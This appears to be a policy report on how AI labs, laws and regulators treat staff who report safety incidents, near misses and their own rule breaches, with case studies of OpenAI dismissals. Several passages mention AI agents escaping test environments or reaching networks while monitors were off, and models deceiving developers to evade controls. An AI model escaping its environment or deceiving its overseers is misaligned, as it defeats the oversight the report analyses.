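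Sullivan did not tell the FTC about the new breach. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through a programme meant to reward people who report security flaws, and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. A new chief executive disclosed the breach a year later and dismissed Sullivan. In October 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing the FTC's proceedings and of concealing a felony. He received three years' probation, and an appeals court upheld the convictions in 2025.

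Prosecutors charged Sullivan for what he did after he learned of the theft, not for letting the hackers in. Somebody at Uber had left the key in the code, a common and dangerous mistake. If Uber had told the FTC promptly, there would have been no cover-up to prosecute, though the company would have faced embarrassing questions and perhaps a penalty.

A lab can draw the same distinction in its own rules. It could respond to the engineer's restart with coaching and still dismiss anyone who deletes the weekend's logs or lies about them. Under the reporting model, raising the penalty only for concealment should encourage reports, but the lab would have to define concealment narrowly. An engineer who needs until Tuesday to understand a strange log entry has not hidden it, and a rule that treats every delay as a cover-up would give someone who is already late a reason never to report.

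Sullivan had also told Uber's chief executive at the time, Travis Kalanick, about the breach, but the warning didn't reach the regulator or the people whose data the hackers had taken. In the same way, staff at a lab could promptly escalate a problem to an executive who then keeps it from the outsiders it affects.

### When sharing a log is both safety work and a breach

Suppose that on Monday the engineer, unsure what the agent was doing, sends the weekend's logs to an outside evaluator, an independent organisation that tests AI models. The evaluator has seen many models misbehave and might recognise the pattern within an hour. By the norms of software teams, this looks like good practice, because the engineer noticed something odd, asked an expert and shared the evidence widely, much as Google recommends for its postmortems.

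The security team sees an employee sending confidential files out of the company without permission, and it has good reason to object. The logs may contain passwords or details of how the lab trains its models, and they describe a working route from a training run to the network. If an intruder is reading the evaluator's email, the engineer has given the intruder that route while it is still open.

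OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 over an alleged leak. He says he had shared a document about safety with three outside researchers to get their comments, after removing what he thought was sensitive.

The software team's blameless investigation also starts from the engineer's reasons, which were good, while the security team starts from the act, because a spy would give the same reasons. Just culture doesn't settle how to treat the engineer, who sent the logs deliberately and may have known the rule. A promise of immunity for the unapproved restart might not cover sending the logs, which was a separate violation.

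If the lab fires the engineer for sending the logs, it may refuse to explain why, since the explanation could reveal their contents. Colleagues may then conclude that the lab punishes safety reports, even if its managers would have welcomed the same logs through an approved channel.

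## What do lab policies and the law promise someone who reports?

An engineer is more likely to use an approved reporting channel if the lab explains what will happen afterwards. OpenAI published its reporting policy in October 2024, and Anthropic published a narrower one in December 2025. In January 2026 xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had still not published theirs, according to *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that advises AI staff who want to raise concerns.

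### OpenAI's two procedures

In the version of its policy dated 12 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) separates misconduct from AI safety concerns and handles them differently.

OpenAI investigates credible reports of misconduct, usually with a team from compliance, employee relations or security in charge. The investigator gathers documents, interviews the people involved and tries to establish whether anyone broke a law or a company policy. The investigator and the appropriate manager then agree on the outcome and "any disciplinary action". OpenAI also considers whether to improve its procedures, and normally updates the reporter within 30 days.

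When someone raises a safety concern, OpenAI conducts a review, which it does not regard as a formal investigation. Its examples of safety concerns include weak monitoring, gaps in alignment work and breaches of its safety framework. The compliance team and relevant experts check whether the right people are making the decision and whether they have enough information. They can escalate the matter to senior leaders, the company's Safety Advisory Group or a board committee, and some of these people have the authority to stop a model.

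The engineer who restarted the training run would have to report both a safety concern (the agent's route to the network) and possible misconduct (the unapproved restart). OpenAI doesn't explain how it would handle such a report, or whether investigators could use what someone admits during a safety review. The compliance team runs the safety reviews and leads some misconduct investigations, so the people who hear an admission may also investigate it. The FAA had a similar arrangement in 1975 and received hardly any reports.

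OpenAI does narrow its definition of misconduct in one helpful way, by including a breach of its own AI safety policies only if it was intentional. An engineer who accidentally keeps the monitor from starting by mistyping a setting should therefore be safe under that heading. But the engineer who restarted the run knew the rule and broke it. Marx would have a manager coach someone who took a common shortcut and sanction only the reckless, but the word "intentional" covers both.

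The items on security and confidentiality have no such limit. OpenAI's examples include bypassing access controls, mishandling restricted data and disclosing confidential information to third parties without permission. If the lab counted the network monitor as a security control, even the mistyped setting might qualify as misconduct. Investigators might well treat an accident leniently, but an employee can't be sure of that beforehand.

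The engineer who sends the weekend's logs to an outside evaluator is in an even weaker position. OpenAI lets staff report to government authorities without telling the company first, but an evaluator is not a government authority. In introducing the policy, OpenAI (2026) says it still forbids staff to reveal trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures. The company alleged a "breach of trust" when it defended its dismissal of safety researchers in October 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

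OpenAI prohibits retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith, and it defines retaliation broadly enough to include isolating a colleague or reducing their responsibilities. But adverse action counts as retaliation only if it was taken because someone spoke up, and OpenAI excludes "honest feedback or performance management". A manager who disciplines the engineer for the restart can therefore say, perhaps truthfully, that the report was not the reason.

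### Anthropic's narrower policy

Anthropic's published policy covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework. Other misconduct falls under policies that it had not made public as of December 2025, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Staff could report anonymously through an outside company's software. Reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was Jared Kaplan at the time, or to Anthropic's president if they concerned that officer. Anthropic also committed to monitoring how well the policy worked, which AIWI says no other frontier lab had done publicly.

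Anthropic issued a new version to staff in February 2026 and published it on 24 March. It added channels, including a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

Many people keep quiet because they aren't sure that what they saw was serious. Leniency doesn't solve that problem, but informal inquiries could help, because a question is easier to send than an accusation. Inquiries would help the engineer less, because very few people have reason to ask whether restarting a run over the weekend with the monitor off breaks the rules.

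The policy might not cover the restart. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July mostly covers what the company must do, such as publish risk reports and arrange outside reviews of them. A rule about who approves a restart would more naturally belong in an internal engineering policy, and a different procedure might then apply.

### No promise of leniency and no automatic punishment

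OpenAI and Anthropic both offer protection from retaliation to people who report, but OpenAI does not promise a lighter penalty to someone who reports their own violation. Anthropic's summary of its policy and AIWI's account of the earlier version describe reporting channels but don't mention a lighter penalty either.

On paper, neither lab seems to practise strict punitive compliance, since punishment doesn't appear to be automatic at either. OpenAI leaves the outcome to the investigator and a manager, and neither Anthropic's summary nor AIWI's account mentions a fixed penalty for violations. A kind manager could therefore treat the engineer much as a hospital with a good just culture would.

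When a lab leaves the response to the manager, the engineer has to guess what it will be. In the reporting model, even a one in five chance of the full penalty was enough to stop the engineer from reporting. The manager may have intended only a quiet talk about Friday evenings, but the engineer had no way of knowing that. A lab that means to be lenient gains little unless it tells people in advance.

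A lab can probably promise leniency for self-reports without waiting for new legislation. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), which summarises the Californian and European rules for lab staff, describes no duty to discipline employees.

### The other labs

Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, scored 12 published safety frameworks in December 2025 and revised their paper in 2026. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* includes three scores on culture, which average out as follows for six of the companies:

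| Company | Speak-up culture | Risk culture | Tone from the top | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 90% | 50% | 50% | 63% |
| xAI | 75% | 50% | 50% | 58% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 10% | 10% | 32% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 10% | 25% | 20% |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 25% | 10% | 12% |
| Meta | 0% | 0% | 10% | 3% |

Anthropic earned its 90% by promising anonymous reporting, protection from retaliation and no contract terms that stop staff from publicly raising safety concerns. Microsoft also offered anonymity and protection from retaliation. xAI promised to protect whistleblowers, including those who tell government agencies about imminent threats to the public.

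These figures are weak evidence of how the companies treat people, because SaferAI scored only the frameworks. OpenAI lost marks because its framework doesn't rule out retaliation, but a separate OpenAI policy does, and AIWI considers that policy the most comprehensive of any frontier lab's. xAI scored three times as high as OpenAI, but it told the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, that its whistleblowing policy was private. Google DeepMind and Meta may have good internal policies that outsiders can't see.

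A company also has little to gain in these ratings by improving its speak-up culture, which accounts for less than 1% of the total score. Speak-up culture is a third of the culture score, which is a tenth of the governance score, which is a quarter of the total. When SaferAI's researchers explain the speak-up scores, they discuss anonymity and retaliation but not how a company treats people who admit their own violations.

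### What the law requires

Companies can rewrite their own policies whenever they like. AIWI points out that such policies generally don't give American employees rights they can enforce in court, because most work under contracts that let the employer dismiss them at will. Legislation is harder to withdraw. This is how the main laws and one pending bill compare:

| Law | Employees it protects | What companies must report | Near misses | Largest fine |
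|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Risk staff who report catastrophic dangers, and any employee in California who reports a breach of the law | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Only some cases of a model deceiving its developer | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Staff can rely on the state's general whistleblower law | Similar incidents within 72 hours | Probably much as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
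| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Staff who tell the authorities about systemic risks | Serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | Mostly excluded, though some security breaches count | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US bill | Staff who report AI dangers or breaches of federal law | Nothing | No provision | No fines, but compensation for the employee |

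### SB 53 and the engineer

California's governor approved *Senate Bill No. 53* in September 2025. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, including publishing and following a safety framework.

The law gives special protection to employees in California whose job includes assessing or managing risk. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a supervisor or a colleague with the power to investigate if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or violating the act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for these employees and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. AIWI noted that OpenAI's policy did not mention the monthly updates,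 though the company may provide them in practice.

An older state law protects everyone else who works in California if they report a breach of any statute. SB 53 makes a large developer's framework legally binding, so if the lab's framework required approval for restarts, an engineer who told a manager about the weekend might be reporting a breach of the law. The lab could not then lawfully punish them for it.

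The lab could still punish the employee for the restart. In a lawsuit under either law, an employer can defend itself by showing, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons if the employee had reported nothing. This demanding standard should make labs wary of giving harsher penalties to people who confess than to people they catch, but it doesn't require labs to be more lenient with people who confess. In the reporting model, the law keeps the penalty for confessing, d, from rising above the penalty for being caught, D. But a self-interested engineer with a 10% chance of being caught would confess only if d were below a tenth of D.

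The law is also of little use for near misses. Kodama and Chen list four kinds of critical safety incident that a developer must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

- a loss of control that kills or injures someone
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer in order to get around the developer's controls

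Only the last of these can be a near miss. Even then, the behaviour must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and it doesn't count if it occurred in a test designed to provoke deception. The agent in the engineer's run found a route to the network while the monitor was off, so it had nobody to deceive, and the lab would not have to report the incident. The break-in at Hugging Face is harder to classify. Nobody was hurt, and it is debatable whether OpenAI's agents deceived their developer or only escaped from their test environment.

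SB 53 lets California share the reports it receives with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack. The state must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety and security. The law also exempts the reports from California's public records law. That is a sensible precaution, because the number of aviation reports in Denmark fell by half after its freedom of information law opened them to the public.

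Outsiders can't yet tell how well any of this works. The Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature its first annual report on critical safety incidents by 1 January 2027, according to State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Until then, the labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents, as Nolan (2026) observes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*.

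### New York, Europe and Congress

Kodama and Chen write that New York's RAISE Act is quite similar to SB 53 but requires more detailed frameworks and much faster reports. A lab will have 72 hours to report, while California usually allows 15 days. Unless the engineer tells someone, the lab may still not know who restarted the run three days after the engineer reads the logs. Faster deadlines for companies therefore make early self-reports more valuable, but they don't make it safer to confess.

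The EU's AI Act is broader. It imposes safety duties on companies that have used at least 10^25 operations to train a model they offer in the EU, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. Companies can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice, as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have done. Meta declined, so it must show compliance another way. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could begin enforcing these duties in August 2026.

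Signatories must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within 2 days, a serious cybersecurity breach within 5, a death within 10, and other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within 15. Most of these categories require actual harm, but a breach might qualify before it harms anyone. For example, the theft of a model is reportable even if the thief has not used it.

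The company must then explain the chain of events and the root cause, and describe any related patterns its monitoring has detected. Those patterns could well include earlier near misses, so a serious incident may belatedly reveal them. The explanation also depends on candour, because a lab can't give an honest account of how an agent got onto a network if the engineer who switched off the monitor is afraid to mention it.

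Unlike the American laws, the Code deals with culture as well as retaliation. Signatories must let staff challenge decisions about risk, and must give those who manage risk an incentive to estimate it correctly. They also promise not to dismiss, demote or otherwise penalise people who give the authorities information about systemic risks. Staff whose contracts come under EU law have had enforceable protection under the EU's Whistleblowing Directive since August 2026. As in California, these rules protect the act of reporting but let the employer decide how to handle the reporter's own violation.

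AIWI warns that in the United States outside California, some safety concerns may not be covered by any whistleblower law. The Supreme Court has held that the Dodd-Frank Act, an important federal statute, protects people from retaliation only if they have reported to the financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and not just to their employer. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill much of this gap by protecting staff who warn either their employer or the government about serious AI dangers, but Congress had not passed it when AIWI wrote in January 2026. The bill deals with retaliation, so it would not require labs to report near misses or to forgive anyone.

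AIWI cites a figure on the risks of reporting internally: 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had gone to their employer first. The share is high partly because most people report internally first, as 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers did in 2021. An employer also can't retaliate against someone whose report it never hears about. But if the engineer wants the route to the network closed, the engineer has to tell the lab, because only the lab can close it.

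### Why a fine can keep a report off paper

In October 2024 Anthropic published a list of ways in which it had not fully followed its own framework. It had completed one round of evaluations three days late, and some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and it responded by clarifying ambiguous rules and tracking compliance more carefully. It also extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, and a critic could object that this relaxed a requirement it had failed to meet. Overall, this was close to a blameless postmortem for a whole company.

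A large developer that published such a list today would be admitting to possible violations of SB 53, each carrying a fine of up to $1 million. Its lawyers would have good reason to question whether it needed to write the list.

The expected cost of writing a report depends on the size of the fine. Suppose a lab has broken its framework, and the regulator has a 10% chance of finding out if staff write nothing down. A full report raises the chance to 40%, because investigators can demand to see it. With a fine of $1 million, the report adds $300,000 to what the lab can expect to pay, which is a small price for learning how an agent reached the network. But a company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million in the EU, and the same report would then add up to €90 million.

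With that much at stake, managers may prefer a phone call, or a meeting with a lawyer present, to a written report. AIWI complains that OpenAI hasn't ruled out using attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential, to shield discussions of employees' reports. An unwritten warning may still reach someone with authority, but other teams can't search for it or compare it with later warnings. A company that expects a fine also has a motive to blame the employee, because its procedures look sound if the fault lies with one engineer.

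Supporters of mandatory reporting can reply that it makes silence riskier. California can fine a large developer for failing to report a critical incident as well as for the original breach. Legally protected employees can go to the attorney general, so a company that hides a breach risks being reported by any of them who know about it. If these employees raise the chance of discovery from 10% to 40% when there is no written report, writing one no longer adds to the expected fine, so the lab might as well write it and benefit from it.

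This is a good reply for serious incidents, but California's deadline starts only when the developer discovers the incident, so a lab that doesn't look has nothing to report. The EU's Code partly closes that gap. According to the Future of Life Institute, signatories must search sources such as media reports and incident databases for serious incidents, and must give users and other outsiders a clear way to report them. In November 2025 the institute found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

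The reply works much less well for near misses. The lab has no duty to tell California about the engineer's weekend, so it risks no extra fine by keeping quiet about the agent. But a written account of the weekend could be evidence that the lab broke its framework. California scales its fines to the severity of the violation, and a regulator could use that discretion to impose smaller fines on companies that come forward. SB 53 does not guarantee this, so the company cannot be sure how its regulator will respond, just as the engineer cannot be sure how the manager will.

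### Voluntary channels for near misses

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, wants to keep near misses out of mandatory reporting. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* argues that a defined event should trigger a formal report to a government, while near misses and other early signs usually belong in the continuous exchange of information among companies, researchers and officials.

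The forum gives two reasons. First, if the law made companies report every anomaly, officials would struggle to find the serious ones, and companies would interpret a vague definition in different ways. Second, the forum argues that companies share less when they expect a penalty, a lawsuit or a competitive disadvantage to follow. If telling another lab about a near miss could trigger a duty to report it to a regulator, a company would have a reason to keep it to itself.

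Members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement in March 2025 to share three kinds of information: exploitable flaws in models, threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use what they learn only for safety and security. The forum reports that the first year led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it gives no figures or examples.

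A broad mandate would bind the forum's members, so they have an interest in the conclusion. But aviation provides good evidence for the point about fear, because pilots told NASA what they would not tell the FAA. The argument for keeping the channel voluntary is weaker. Denmark's successful aviation scheme made reporting compulsory, but it kept reports confidential and protected reporters from prosecution. A government could similarly require AI companies to report near misses to a body that has no power to fine them.

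The agreement also leaves out much of what happened in the engineer's run. The agent's ability to reach the network might count as a dangerous capability or a flaw. But an approver who doesn't answer on Friday evenings and a monitor so slow that people switch it off fit none of the three categories, although other labs may well have the same problems. The forum can pass on only what its members already know. Its limits on the use of shared information apply to the companies that receive it, so they would not stop the engineer's employer from using the original report in a disciplinary case.

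## What do dismissals, whistleblower cases and surveys show about AI lab staff?

Written policies give managers so much discretion that lab staff have to judge the risk of reporting partly from what has happened to their colleagues. Most of the well-known cases come from OpenAI. They mainly involve people who criticised the company or shared information outside it, but one of the people OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 says she had promptly reported her own mistake.

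### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and safety at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the company's exit agreement, which would have permanently barred him from criticising OpenAI or mentioning that the agreement existed. By refusing, he risked losing shares he had already earned, which made up about 85% of his family's net worth. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* puts the value of the shares at nearly $2 million.

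Vox published the terms in May. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised and said he hadn't known the company could take back people's shares, although Vox reported that he and other leaders had approved the provision. OpenAI dropped the clause, released most former employees from it and said it had never cancelled anyone's vested shares. Anthropic removed similar terms from its severance agreements that summer.

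OpenAI seems to have used such agreements since 2017, and more than 500 people may have signed them. A count of former employees' public complaints from those years would omit any that the agreements suppressed, so it might understate how many people left unhappy.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements, create anonymous reporting channels, support open criticism and not retaliate against staff who share confidential information about risks. The last request goes well beyond protecting internal complaints. OpenAI and its former staff were still arguing about a similar request in 2026.

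All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously. The only current employee to give his name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who still leads a research team there. Five people are too few to compare the two companies, but the four at OpenAI evidently saw some risk in signing openly.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and that rigorous debate was crucial. It also pointed to an anonymous hotline it had opened in April. Google did not respond to journalists. In July, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's agreements illegally stopped staff from warning regulators.

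### Two earlier dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 for sharing a document with outside researchers. That June, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it was normal at OpenAI at the time to ask outsiders for comments on safety ideas. He had also received a formal warning for sending board members a memo criticising the company's security. According to Aschenbrenner, OpenAI told him the memo was why it was firing him instead of giving him another warning. OpenAI told the *New York Times* that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

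In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president who led its product policy team. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that she had opposed a plan to allow erotic content in ChatGPT, and that OpenAI said it had dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation absolutely false. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

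In both cases the company cited misconduct and denied punishing anyone for speaking up. An employer would say this whether it had a good reason for the dismissal or was retaliating, so outsiders can learn very little from the denials. They can also learn very little from the fact that someone lost their job after raising a concern, because people who raise concerns sometimes break rules too.

### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026

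On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the investigation into the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and had examined OpenAI's internal records of the incident. Balesni was also working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' written reasoning readable, so that people can check it for signs of misbehaviour. Jasmine Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

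OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and had broken the company's trust, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. A week later, they published a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, said they had acted within the working norms of the time. This is how each of them describes the dispute, in the letter and in posts on X:

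| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details, kept his managers informed and never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | It was an accident, and she reported it within minutes |

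Wang says she had permission to access the executive's inbox because she was helping with recruitment. When she no longer needed access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but IT did not. The executive's messages appeared among her own, with nothing to show whose they were. After she clicked on a sensitive one, she told the executive and asked IT again to remove her access.

Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. In a post quoted in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he said that nobody had told him what he had said to METR or when, and that he had received nothing in writing.

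OpenAI answered the letter on 9 October, saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and followed a thorough investigation (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told NPR that all three had violated policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also released a memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

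These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Korbak could have had permission to talk to METR and still shared something he should not have. Wang could have reported one accident promptly and broken the rules on another occasion, though OpenAI has not publicly described any other occasion.

### What OpenAI has not disclosed

OpenAI has not said which information the three mishandled, who received it or which rules they broke. Nolan noted that Bloomberg had reported that some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. If so, it might have helped an intruder or a competitor, which would strengthen OpenAI's case for dismissing them. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

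OpenAI has some good reasons to keep quiet in public. A detailed explanation might reveal the secrets it was trying to protect, and employers rarely discuss individual staff. But secrecy can't explain why OpenAI would not tell Korbak what he had said to METR. Its lawyers may have wanted to avoid giving him material for a lawsuit, but without those details he can't rebut the charge and his former colleagues can't learn from it.

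In the letter, Korbak and colleagues also answer accusations that OpenAI has not made publicly. They deny leaking a story to *The Information* about a model design that would be harder to monitor, and say the story damaged their work. They had also heard rumours about a memo to the board, which the company had never raised with them.

Supporters of whistleblowers have taken the researchers' side. Koch (2026), writing with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, pointed out that OpenAI had just promised outside evaluators more access and had been slow to disclose several incidents involving its agents. The slow disclosures are a reason not to simply take the company's word, but a slow disclosure in August is not evidence about what Korbak told METR. Nor does a promise of access authorise each employee to decide what to hand over.

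Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, was more cautious. Nolan quotes him as saying he had no firm opinion because he didn't know what the researchers had shared or with whom. He knew of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety organisations, and thought there probably shouldn't be one.

*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in late October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's model pause in place until there is independent oversight.

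### What colleagues may conclude

Suppose one of Wang's former colleagues has made an honest mistake. The colleague mostly believes OpenAI, but thinks there is a three in ten chance that Wang lost her job over an accident she had reported, and that the same would happen to anyone else. In the reporting model, the colleague says nothing if the chance of discovery is below three in ten, unless conscience or concern about the hazard makes up the difference. So OpenAI could lose reports even if it is telling the truth and most of its staff believe it.

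The colleague might decide differently about an email, because mail systems often record who opened what. If the chance of discovery were one in two, reporting would still be the better choice. Doubts about how a lab treats self-reports therefore do the most damage where the lab is least able to discover problems itself, as with the engineer who restarted a training run with the monitor off.

Korbak and Balesni complain in their letter that everyone at OpenAI "is left guessing where the line is" between permitted and forbidden conversations. They say the company was still writing its policies while the Hugging Face investigation was under way. Staff who are unsure what is allowed will probably be overcautious and avoid some conversations with evaluators that the company would have welcomed.

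Dismissal could still have benefits. If the three did share sensitive technical details, a strong response may deter others from doing so and make executives more willing to give evaluators access. It might also encourage staff to raise concerns with a manager instead of an outsider. OpenAI would get more of these benefits, and lose fewer useful conversations, if it told staff exactly what they may share. This is one of the letter's recommendations, which the research leader "strongly" agreed with in a memo.

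### Has reporting fallen?

Korbak and co-authors say the dismissals have made their former colleagues at OpenAI afraid to speak. They may well be right, since they know many people there, but they are also defending their own conduct and give no figures. Nobody has published a count of the concerns that OpenAI staff raised before and after the dismissals. The evidence that staff became less willing to speak is therefore much weaker than for Dutch air traffic control, where reports halved after a prosecution.

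The closest thing to a baseline is a July 2026 petition calling for slower AI development, which 394 OpenAI employees signed. Many staff were evidently willing then to disagree publicly with the industry's direction. But signing a petition alongside hundreds of colleagues is much less risky than reporting your own mistake, so even if a second petition drew half as many signatures, that would be little evidence about self-reports.

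OpenAI could settle part of the question by publishing monthly figures from its reporting channels. Karl Koch, who founded AIWI, has called on labs to publish such figures along with what happened to each report, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. But OpenAI was discovering more incidents involving its agents in the same months, so reports could have risen even if each employee had become less willing to make one.

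AIWI describes anonymous accounts from February 2026 that OpenAI's security team had connected a version of ChatGPT to internal messages, email and documents, and used it to work out which employees had access to information in leaked news stories. This makes leakers easier to catch, but it may also make staff doubt that an anonymous report to the company's hotline would stay anonymous.

### Cases at other labs

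Anthropic's best-known case is the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher. He left in September 2026 after three years and accused the industry of gambling with people's lives, in posts that 100 million people saw, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman's *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported that a senior colleague publicly agreed with him. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that even an extra year or two to work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk, according to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026).

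Coxon's case shows little about how Anthropic treats people who report problems and want to stay. The colleague who agreed with him is slightly better evidence because that person still had a job to lose, but senior staff can often say things a junior engineer would not risk saying.

The older Google cases come from outside Google DeepMind. Timnit Gebru, who studied AI ethics at Google, left in 2020 after executives blocked a paper that her manager had approved. She says Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Jack Poulson resigned after asking for about a month for answers about a censored search engine Google was building for China.

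Meta took legal action against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, after she published a critical book about the company in 2025. Meta used an arbitration clause in her contract to stop her promoting the book, according to Transformer. Meta said the book mixed old claims with false accusations. Engineers at Meta's AI division can see how the company responded, although she was not reporting an AI near miss. Neither Meta nor Google's parent, Alphabet, answered when Transformer asked about their approach to whistleblowing.

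In 2025, more than 30 current and former xAI workers who labelled training data told journalists that the company's chatbot, Grok, had produced child sexual abuse material when users asked for it. According to AIWI, xAI's safety team had raised concerns about such material internally, and nobody had acted on them. AIWI did not ask xAI or the other companies in its collection for comment. If AIWI's account is right, the failure at xAI came after staff had spoken up, as it did when United's pilots warned about the approach to Dulles.

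### Which cases become public

AIWI reviewed more than 70 whistleblowing cases and published 22 of them, six named and 16 anonymous. All six named people tried internal channels before going outside, and AIWI credits each case with some change at the company. Three of the six later founded organisations, while Lukasz Krupski, who had reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 but still can't find work.

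Whistleblower cases that had no effect are less likely to become well known, so the well-known ones don't show that whistleblowing always changes something. Public cases also make internal channels look worse than they are, because people have no reason to call a journalist when a manager promptly fixes the problem they reported. But these cases leave out everyone who noticed something and kept quiet.

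OpenAI accounts for six of the 16 anonymous cases and xAI for five, but these counts aren't a sound basis for ranking the labs. Suppose staff at each of two labs have 100 serious concerns in a year. Lab A resolves 80, and its staff are confident enough to take one in four of the remaining 20 to the press. Lab B resolves only 20, but its staff are so frightened that they take just one in 40 of the remaining 80 to the press. The public would hear of five cases at Lab A and two at Lab B, although Lab B is far worse at dealing with concerns.

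The cases are also the wrong kind of evidence for most questions about discipline, because the six named whistleblowers complained about their employers' conduct and none is known for confessing to breaking a safety rule. Journalists have no story to write when an engineer reports an unapproved restart and gets a quiet talk from the manager, and if the engineer says nothing, there isn't even an internal record.

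### Surveys of AI staff

Surveys can in principle reach people who stayed silent. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey by Movchan Agency, a communications agency, in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a "safety, capability, or accuracy" concern because speaking up felt professionally risky. More than half said this had happened more than once.

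The question covered more than safety, although the headline described the result as silence about safety. Nearly a quarter of the respondents thought their company overstated what its AI could do, and someone who once watched an exaggerated sales demonstration without objecting would count towards the 82%. The question also doesn't measure how often staff report concerns, because an engineer who raised 50 concerns and withheld one would answer the same way as an engineer who never raised any.

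"AI workers" could include anyone from a researcher at OpenAI to a programmer adding a chatbot to a shopping website. Without a known sample size and recruitment method, the figure is not reliable evidence about frontier labs. The agency also has an interest in the result, because it advises on communications and many respondents said they would leave for a company with a more honest public position.

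People in the same sample gave reasons that included fear of being blacklisted by the industry (about 42%) and fear of losing equity (40%). In the reporting model, conscience can be enough to make someone report when the penalty is mild, but not when it is severe. Unvested shares make dismissal a more severe penalty, so a lab that pays its staff largely in shares may need to be more explicit about leniency than a hospital does.

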